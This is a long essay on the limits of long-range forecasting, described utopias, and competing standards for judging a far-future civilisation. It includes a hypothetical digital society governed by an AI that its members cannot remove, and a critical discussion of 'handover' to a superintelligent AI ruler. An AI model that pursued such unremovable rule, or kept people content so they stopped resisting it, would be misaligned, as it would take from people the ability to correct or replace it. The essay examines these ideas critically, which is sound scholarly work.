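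Some of the best evidence on long-range political forecasting covers only 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

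The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
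| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true average rate of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well 25 years ahead, giving an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Border specialists did no better than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in the border forecasts and found that both groups would do no better than answering 50 per cent every time when forecasting just over 50 years ahead.

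The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, nuclear specialists put it at 5 per cent on average and the others at 13 per cent. For the next hundred years, the averages were 40 and 42 per cent, so specialist knowledge made almost no difference to the longer forecast.

These questions were fairly easy, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and the forecasters only had to give probabilities for events that somebody else had already thought of. A forecaster in 1700 could not have understood a question about nuclear weapons. We probably could not understand many of the important questions about life in 10,000 years either.

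Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the facts needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel later judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had (Albright, 2002). Forecasters can also misjudge which problems are hardest. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), the historian Ada Palmer says that the fourteenth-century poet Petrarch expected war to be easier to defeat than plague, but humanity has since made more progress against plague.

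Debate doesn't necessarily help either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" discuss threats to humanity for four months. The superforecasters were generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

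People also underestimate how much they will change themselves. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. This let them compare the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. At every age, people expected less change in their personality, values and tastes than people ten years older remembered. In one of the studies, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see a band today that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

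Part of this gap may be reasonable, because someone who is equally likely to become more or less outgoing may do best to predict no change. But that doesn't explain why people also underestimated how often their favourite foods and hobbies would be different. False memories of change could also explain some of the gap, although a separate group that took personality tests about ten years apart changed about as much as people in the main study remembered changing.

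The study is not directly about whole societies. Still, if people can't foresee their own tastes at 50, they will probably imagine the people of the distant future as much like themselves, with better machines.

### Why do described utopias put readers off?

A writer could describe a desirable society without predicting that it will exist. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, notes that hardly anyone now tries, while dystopias get much more attention. His follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, lists three reasons why descriptions of utopia disappoint. They sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge. They sound uniform because it is hard to describe a world of people who live very differently from one another, and a single recommended way of life seems totalitarian. They sound alien because many people are uncomfortable with anything too far from what they know.

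Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) is a good test, because Bellamy wrote that he intended it "in all seriousness, as a forecast". Its hero, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. Poverty has gone, and everyone works for the nation from age 21 to 45 and receives an equal share of what it produces.

The book is dull in places. Much of it consists of West's host explaining the economy, and the most gripping chapter is a nightmare in which West is back among the slums of 1887. The society it describes is also uniform. Shops all over the country offer the same goods, and anyone who can work but persistently refuses is kept in solitary confinement on bread and water. William Morris disliked this vision so much that he wrote a rival utopia, *News from Nowhere* (1890), full of small communities and handicrafts.

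The people in Bellamy's *Looking Backward* court, dine and converse much like well-off Bostonians of the 1880s. Bellamy made the future comfortable for his readers by keeping most of their manners, which also made it a poor forecast.

Edward Bellamy's utopian novel *Looking Backward* was so popular that admirers founded more than 150 clubs to promote its ideas. Readers who knew poverty and strikes at first hand could see at once what they would gain. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* describes the medieval myth of Cockaigne, a land of plenty where everyone stays young. Such plenty would have appealed to a hungry peasant, but many people today already have as much food as they want and still don't think they live in utopia. A utopia appeals most to people who have the problems it solves, and nobody has yet faced the problems of a million-year-old civilisation.

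Fiction is also biased towards certain kinds of society. Palmer points out that empires are easy to write about because a few characters hold the power, and that a novel about a complicated republic with 52 interlocking offices is much harder to write. The divided institutions that might protect a civilisation from tyranny would be hard to write about for the same reason. It would also be hard to write a dramatic ending in which a council prevents a disaster by spending three years on a treaty.

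*Actually possible* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes two ways of imagining utopia, each with a problem. "Concrete" utopias give details but usually end up as slightly improved versions of the present. "Sublime" utopias avoid this by stressing that a truly wonderful future would be beyond our understanding, but they leave little to care about. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of our own lives and imagining how much further life could improve in the same direction.

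This is a good way to see that life could be far better than it is, though it is little help in understanding how a society would work. Many of people's best moments, such as finishing a hard piece of work or seeing a sick child recover, also depend on difficulty. It isn't obvious what the equivalent moments would be in a world without illness or necessary work.

### What would there be left to do?

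Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" at technological maturity, where people have dealt with war and poverty and machines can do practically everything better than humans.

Losing paid work is only the shallow part of the problem. People without jobs could still shop, exercise, study and bring up children, but they do these things partly for the results. Suppose software chose clothes you liked better than those you'd pick yourself, a drug kept you fit, a machine put knowledge straight into your brain, and a robot was a more patient parent than you could be. Most practical reasons for making an effort would disappear. If people could also adjust their minds, they wouldn't need to do anything to feel happy or avoid boredom.

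Bostrom still thinks such a life could be extremely good. He offers five lines of defence:

- pleasure, which could be far more intense and lasting than it is now
- the quality of experience, such as enjoyment that comes from understanding or beauty
- activities that people do for their own sake
- artificial purposes, which people adopt so that they have something to strive for
- social and cultural ties that make it matter who does something

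Golf shows how an artificial purpose works. The golfer's aim is to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club. A machine that dropped the ball in would not achieve this for her, because the aim includes her own effort. Other people can also supply such purposes, for example by caring whether a friend finishes a climb without help.

The last defence is that some purposes remain real even if machines are better at every task, because their value lies partly in who acts. These purposes don't depend on inventing a game. A robot can keep a grave tidy, but it can't honour a woman's memory on behalf of her grandson. Someone who has promised to attend a wedding can't keep that promise by sending someone else, even a better guest. Religious practice, family traditions and some kinds of art may work in the same way.

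The main doubt about purposes such as winning a game is whether they matter enough. Losing at golf does little harm, but a surgeon's mistake may kill someone, and some people find meaning in work because others depend on it. Bostrom accepts that a solved world might offer less purpose of this kind. He thinks its other goods could more than make up for the loss. That is plausible, but somebody who thinks being needed is essential to a good life has no reason to accept the exchange.

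Evidence from people without work is mixed. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, its workers had far more time to read. But Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging. The villagers were also very poor. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported that Swedish winners of large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Most winners continued to work, though, and both groups lived in societies that still needed human labour, which is very different from a world where nobody has to do anything.

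If machines guarded civilisation better than people could, giving people the job to provide them with a lasting purpose would increase the expected number of deaths. If human guards raised the annual existential risk from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 billion, civilisation's chance of lasting a billion years would fall from 90 per cent to 37 per cent. People could still help decide which risks to accept, since their values matter there as well as their competence.

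Kelly (2026) raises a different objection in *Protopia*, arguing that new problems drive progress and that a world without them would stagnate. This is a strong argument against stopping now, but it is weaker at technological maturity, when little technical progress remains to be made and people could still set themselves new problems in art or mathematics.

In "Fun Theory", a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to say what would keep such a life worth living. He thinks people need challenges that are new in kind, since climbing a thousand nearly identical mountains would get dull. Their lives should keep improving, involve their bodies and senses, and depend on their own skill. They may also be happier in small communities, where someone can be the best musician, than if they compare themselves with billions of strangers.

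Yudkowsky also worries that people could lose their influence over their own history. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful society, and its human citizens seldom affect anything important. Yudkowsky would rather not create superior minds that live alongside people and take over the most important roles. A powerful AI could instead work more like a law of nature, preventing the worst outcomes and leaving the rest to human effort.

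Bostrom mostly asks how people could live well when machines can do everything, whereas Yudkowsky wants to limit what machines do for people. Limits would give people's choices some real consequences again, but only bearable ones. Few people would let a child die of a curable disease so that human doctors could have the satisfaction of looking for the cure. A society could leave people to organise their own towns, friendships and discoveries, where the stakes would be real but moderate. If people could lift the limits whenever they liked, the purpose they gained would also be partly artificial, as it is in golf.

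### Can people imagine it better?

One way to imagine such a civilisation is to describe its conditions instead of scenes from it. MacAskill's list for a viatopia and Nozick's framework for many communities both do this, without prescribing how anyone should spend the day. In a survey by Karnofsky, a utopia based on freedom was the third most popular, although its description didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment. Conditions are also better suited to very long periods. Astronomers can predict the brightness of the Sun in a billion years far better than anyone can predict national borders in fifty years, so a civilisation can at least know some of the physical limits it will face.

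A list of the conditions such a civilisation must meet can hide conflicts between them. Privacy and protection from homemade weapons are both desirable, for example, but they conflict when someone must decide whether inspectors may enter a house. A list is also hard to care about. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argues that a concrete vision does more for discussion than an abstract and heavily hedged one. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects many of his details to be wrong but hopes to capture the general character of what will happen. He is mostly writing about the first decade after powerful AI arrives, and a similar description of the next 10,000 years would probably get even the general character wrong.

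Planners often write several scenarios to avoid committing to one. In 1972 Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell presented managers with scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices, about a year before prices quadrupled. Comparing scenarios can reveal that a plan works in only one future. But a few scenarios can't cover all the possibilities, since 20 yes-or-no questions about a society have more than a million combinations of answers.

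Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but its average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47 per cent against 0.14 per cent). Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even though it makes the story easier to believe. Ten independent details that are each 80 per cent likely have only an 11 per cent chance of all being true.

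Scenarios are more useful if different people write them. In *Beyond optimization*, Foresight Institute and Ava (2026) announced that they would commission writers from outside the usual AI debate to describe the future with AI that those writers would want. Although they would all still be people of the 2020s, more writers would raise more problems and bring a wider range of tastes, and their disagreements might show where a plan that suits one person would trap another.

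Yudkowsky recommends imagining a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for some time. An exhausted peasant may be delighted to hear that nobody will ever have to work again, but he may not feel the same way two months later. Imagining a typical day quickly shows whether people would have anything to do. It also makes strange customs less alarming, because the inhabitants would have grown up with them, just as we grew up with much that would shock Benjamin Franklin.

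The inhabitants of an imagined civilisation can be content with almost anything if someone has designed them to be. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions people from before birth to like their place in society, and most of them do. So an inhabitant's approval is good evidence that a future is good only if she could have come to disapprove, knows about other ways of living and is free to complain. These conditions don't settle whether a future is worse simply because it is alien to us.

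*Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) focuses more on the attitude people bring to imagining the future. The philosopher Stephen Cave argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope, and asks how AGI could help create the conditions for human flourishing. The DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, published the essay on its website. Amodei warns that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, though the institute's essays represent their authors' views and not Google's.

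Humility is a good safeguard against rulers who are sure they know how everyone should live. It also fits the evidence on prediction, which gives nobody grounds for confidence about the distant future. But being humble isn't enough to decide what kind of society to aim for, and two equally humble people might want completely different ones. Humility also helps less with irreversible choices, such as settling other stars.

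## By what standard could such a civilisation be judged?

Two people could know every fact about a distant civilisation and still disagree about whether it was wonderful or terrible. They could therefore also disagree about whether it was safe, because a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe.

One hypothetical society has a trillion members, most of them digital minds (programs that appear to be conscious). It has been at peace for a million years. Nobody dies, has to work or has any privacy. The members endorse the AI system that governs them but could not remove it if they changed their minds. For comparison, a second, equally safe society has 10 billion biological humans, who live for 100 years, have jobs, keep secrets and elect their governments.

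People could judge the digital society by what they want now, by what they would want after ideal reflection, by what its inhabitants think of it, or by an impartial theory of value.

### What people want now

Most people today would probably choose the human society. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that this preference can be reasonable even if human life isn't best from a neutral point of view. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, explains that Agar is a species relativist. On this view, members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another, so humans should judge by human standards. Agar welcomes moderate enhancement, which takes people roughly to the limits of what humans can already do, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond.

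Bostrom expects radically enhanced minds to still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Agar doubts this in *Humanity's End*, and Bronstein shares his doubts in a *Book review* (2010) of it. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but few people greatly enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair. Digital minds might find our novels and friendships just as dull.

Agar thinks the same thing could happen within one life. According to *Weak transhumanism*, he expects radically enhanced people to find their earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, which would in effect kill their past selves. If the first digital minds were once human, it might then be misleading to say nobody in their society dies.

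Blackford replies that human values vary widely and don't necessarily include a wish to stay human. People have always resented ageing and their own limits, and wanting to change human nature may be part of human nature. Someone who hates the thought of dying has a very human reason to prefer the digital society. Agar's argument therefore allows people to prefer human ways of living, but it doesn't show that everyone should.

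The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the familiar on different grounds. He imagined a man replacing his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called this "surely a ghastly scenario". *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* connects this reaction with his belief that "certain things are to be taken as they come". In his view, we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them.

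That gives people a reason not to replace themselves. It is less clear how that reason applies a million years from now, because neither the digital minds nor the humans of that time exist yet. But the human species already exists, and people can want it to continue for the same reason they want an old forest or a language to survive.

### How much does disgust show?

Some people would reject the digital society simply because it repels them. The philosopher Evan Williams gave a reason to distrust such feelings in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Nearly every past society committed some terrible wrong, such as slavery, that most of its members didn't recognise, so ours is probably committing one too. A society can also go wrong in many ways, for example in how it treats animals, prisoners or foreigners, so even one that got most of these questions right would probably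 make a serious mistake somewhere.

People learn much of their disgust, including mistaken disgust, from the society they grow up in. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Blackford adds that if our ancestors had foreseen changes we now welcome, such as the loss of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented them.

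Disgust at a future society is still some evidence that it is bad. In 1788 British abolitionists published a diagram of enslaved people packed into the ship *Brookes*, and the revulsion it caused was a sound response to a wrong. Suppose people would recoil from 80 per cent of bad futures and from 50 per cent of good but strange ones. Someone who thought a future equally likely to be good or bad, and then found it disgusting, should raise the probability that it is bad to about 62 per cent. This evidence is far too weak to condemn a whole society, but it is a reason to find out what causes the disgust.

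Discomfort at the digital society's minds without bodies could be mere unfamiliarity. Discomfort at its lack of privacy has stronger grounds, because secret police have often used private information to control people, and nobody can remove this government. If that discomfort faded once people learned that the system never used such information against anyone, they were probably worried about persecution. If it remained, they may value privacy for its own sake.

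### Choosing for people who will have changed

Preferences are especially hard to use when the choice will change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. Paul (2019) uses the example of becoming a vampire. A friend who has done it can recommend it, but you can't know what it is like until you become one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives parenthood as the standard real example.

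Ordinary decision theory tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. To do this, they need to know how much they value each outcome, and their values must not depend on what they choose. Suppose that humanity can become digital or stay as it is, and that people would give the two societies these scores out of 100:

| | Score from people who stayed human | Score from people who became digital |
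|---|---|---|
| Human society | 70 | 10 |
| Digital society | 20 | 90 |

Whether humanity stays as it is or becomes digital, people will be glad of the choice afterwards. If people alive now, who are still human, score the two societies, humanity should stay as it is. But if the people who would live in each society score their own, the digital one gets 90 and the human one 70. Decision theory can use either set of scores but doesn't determine which is right. The second comparison also assumes that a point means the same for both kinds of mind, and it would favour any change that made people easier to please.

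Chan (2016), in *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle*, notes the common reply to Paul that decision procedures are built to handle uncertainty. This helps people who don't know how good digital life would be, because they can use a range of estimates, but not with the scores above, where nothing is uncertain and people still have to decide whose values count.

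Paul's own answer is that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out moral reasons and neglects people's sense of who they are. The objection is even stronger for a whole species, because one generation could, out of curiosity, commit everyone who came later to a new life.

Blackford thinks people manage everyday transformations, such as becoming a doctor or a parent, partly because they have seen others go through them. Nobody has yet seen a radically enhanced person, so he recommends starting with moderate changes and stopping regularly to assess the results. A few volunteers might live as digital minds for a century and then report back, ideally with some way to return.

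Gradual change would give people much better information, but it could also change the people doing the judging. Each generation might accept one small step because the previous step had already altered its values. After a hundred generations, people could arrive at a society that the first generation would have rejected and that no one had chosen as a whole.

### What would people want after reflection?

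We could instead judge such a civilisation by what people alive now would want if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and could vividly imagine each kind of life. This would exclude preferences that depend on ignorance. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on roughly this basis, following people's idealised wishes where those wishes agreed.

However, people who start with the same values might reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions. Suppose two sisters both value privacy and companionship. One first spends a year among minds that share all their thoughts. She comes to love it, and later arguments for privacy sound to her like arguments for loneliness. The other starts by studying the history of secret police and decides never to try sharing her thoughts. Neither has made a factual error, but only the first now approves of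 the digital society.

One response is to consider many routes and trust only the conclusions that most of them reach. If 95 out of 100 reasonable routes led people to accept the digital society, that would strongly support it. If only 50 did, the result would be inconclusive by this standard.

Somebody would still have to decide which routes were reasonable. A year of shared thoughts might improve the first sister's judgement or might simply change her, and we can't tell which without already having a view of what good judgement is. Paul's problem therefore arises again within the process that was supposed to solve it.

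A further problem is that humanity could follow only one route through a real long reflection and would never see where the others led. Several communities could reduce this problem by reflecting separately for a few centuries before comparing their conclusions. Agreement between communities that had started from different traditions would be much better evidence than a consensus within a single debate.

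### Do the inhabitants know best?

The digital society's members know what it is like to live there, and they approve of it. An outsider who condemned it would be claiming that a trillion contented minds are wrong about their own lives.

But the governing system has educated most of the civilisation's members, and may have designed many of them. People often adjust their wishes to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Members who can't remove their government may similarly have stopped wanting to.

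The more likely a bad society is to win its members' approval, the weaker that approval is as evidence that a society is good. Suppose a good society has a 90 per cent chance of winning its members' approval and a bad one has a 30 per cent chance. If we first thought a society equally likely to be good or bad, learning that its members approve of it should make us 75 per cent confident that it is good. If a bad society were as likely as a good one to win approval, we should stay at 50 per cent.

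A million years of unbroken approval strengthens the worry that the system keeps its members content whether or not it is good. If there had been even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that they would turn against it, they would almost certainly have done so in that time. The system must therefore be either extraordinarily good or extraordinarily effective at keeping people content.

A system's influence on its members' values doesn't by itself make their approval worthless, since parents and schools shape everyone's values. The society could test whether its members were able to reject the system by letting independent communities bring up some minds outside the system's influence, and letting everyone compare the two ways of life and move between them. If most of the outsiders chose to join and few insiders left, the members' approval would deserve a lot of weight. If the system prevented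 such a test, we should be much more suspicious of their approval.

### Total, average and person-affecting views

An impartial theory gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight, regardless of their species or when they live. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 units in the digital society and 8 in the human one, where a year worth 0 is no better or worse for someone than not existing.

| Measure | Digital society | Human society | Which is better |
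|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing each year | 6 trillion | 80 billion | Digital |
| Average for each year of life | 6 | 8 | Human |
| Average for each lifetime, if all digital minds have lived the full million years | 6 million | 800 | Digital |
| Benefit to people alive when humanity chooses | Depends on what happens to them | Depends on what happens to them | Unclear |

On the total view, the digital society is better by a factor of 75 because it has so many more minds. It would still be better if each digital year were worth just over 0.08 units, a hundredth of the value of a human year. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for results of this kind, in which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

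On the total view, the digital society could also be the better choice despite a high risk that the digital minds aren't conscious. If they weren't, their lives would contain no wellbeing. But anyone with just 1.4 per cent credence that they were conscious would still expect more total wellbeing from the digital society than from the human one.

Average views avoid these results, but their verdict depends on what they average. The human society has a higher average than the digital society per year of life but a far lower one per lifetime, because nobody in the digital society dies. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would also conflict with Ord's assumption that value is separable across time. Average views also imply, unattractively, that adding someone whose years were worth 7 units would make the human society worse even if nobody else lost anything.

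On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody in particular. The two societies would contain different people a million years from now, and on most versions of these views, creating a happy person doesn't benefit that person. The comparison then depends on how the choice would affect people who already exist when humanity makes it. The digital society would be better for them if they could join it and enjoy a million years of life. It would be worse if digital minds displaced them, or if Agar is right that becoming so different would amount to losing themselves.

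The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that every theory of population ethics violates at least one of several conditions that most people find compelling. This makes it rash to judge a million-year society by one theory alone, though it isn't a reason to give up on such theories.

### Whose ideal is it?

Somebody also has to choose the theory. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the study of existential risk has mostly relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the total view, longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that there is value in exploring ways of being beyond the human. Cremer and Kemp object that a small and powerful group is treating its own ideals as humanity's potential.

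They think few people share all these beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the total view. Of the 760 members who responded to a 2007 World Transhumanist Association survey, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

The choice of ideals affects which futures count as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp point out that because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. By this definition, the human society in the comparison would be a catastrophe if it stopped developing technology, while the digital society might count as a success.

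Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which societies are good, and giving many more people a say in which risks are worth taking. They accept that an unpopular view can be right. Abolitionists, for example, were once a small minority. A vote among people alive now would also exclude future people, who would have to live with the result.

Values are also hard to exclude altogether. A study confined to extinction would provide no grounds for objecting to a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive. It would also leave out most of the decisions still facing a civilisation that had almost eliminated the risk of extinction.

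These replies justify using some values to define an existential catastrophe, but not using one group's values. Scholars could reserve the term for losses that people with very different outlooks would recognise, such as extinction or permanent enslavement. Neither a quiet human future nor a vast digital one would then count as a catastrophe by definition, and people would be free to choose between them.

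### Is kind rule enough?

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects to futures in which a superintelligent AI rules people, even if it rules them well. People would be comfortable, but they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. Teslo discusses a version by Scott Alexander in which people satisfy themselves that an AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that they could ever establish that the AI was fully aligned, and asks when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement.

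Supporters call this "handover". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours it, but says it is extremely unpopular with the general public. If so, handover does badly by the standard of what people want now, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint about small groups also applies to it.

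The digital society's members approve of their government, but that doesn't mean they govern themselves. John Locke described a man who is asleep when others carry him into a room with someone he longs to see and lock the door. When he wakes, he is happy to stay, though he isn't free to leave. The digital society's members are in much the same position. They also have no labour to withhold, so, as in accounts of gradual disempowerment, the system has little practical need to respond to their wishes.

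The founders' consent could partly defend the system. Because nobody dies, the founders who agreed to it might still be alive, which isn't true of any old human constitution. But members created later never agreed to it, and a founder might think differently after half a million years.

Self-government in existing democracies is also limited, since one voter among 100 million almost never decides an election. But voters can remove a government if enough of them want to, while the digital society's members can't even if they all agree.

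The most practical reply is that the alternatives may be worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but finds most other plans for a world with superintelligent AI either worse or too unstable to last. The only better option he knows of is not to build such AI. If he is right, people who had already built it might reasonably accept machine rule as the lesser evil, but they would still have lost something important.

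The members could limit their loss of self-government by giving the system narrower powers. It might prevent wars and extreme cruelty while leaving all other decisions to the members, who could replace it through a slow and demanding procedure. Someone who regards self-government as one good among many might accept this arrangement in return for a million years of peace, but someone who regards it as a right would also want to know whether the members could use the procedure in practice.

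### Where the standards agree

Great suffering would count against the digital society by all four standards. If one member in a million were in agony, a million minds would be suffering, perhaps for a million years. Most people alive now would be appalled, and few careful routes of reflection seem likely to end in indifference. The victims would not endorse their condition unless someone had altered them to do so. Their suffering would lower total and average welfare, and most person-affecting views hold that creating someone whose life is not worth living harms that person.

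The agreement has limits, because on the total view this suffering could still be acceptable if everyone else were happy enough. But the agreement gives people with different values a reason to work together to prevent the suffering, and a society without privacy should at least be able to find the victims easily.

The standards also give reasons to keep the ability to change course. People alive now can't be sure what they would want after more thought, and reflection may never be complete. The inhabitants' approval is better evidence if they can withdraw it. Anyone relying on an impartial theory may have chosen the wrong one. Evan Williams similarly argued that because a society is probably committing wrongs it hasn't discovered, it should put serious effort into looking for them and be flexible enough to act on what it finds.

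The power to replace the governing system might make the digital society less safe. Suppose the society's existential risk is 1 in 10 billion per year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has a hidden flaw that would halve the value of the next billion years if left uncorrected. Members who could replace the system would soon find and correct the flaw. That power would then be just worth having if it doubled the existential risk. If it raised the risk tenfold, the expected loss from the added risk would be far greater than the expected loss from the flaw.
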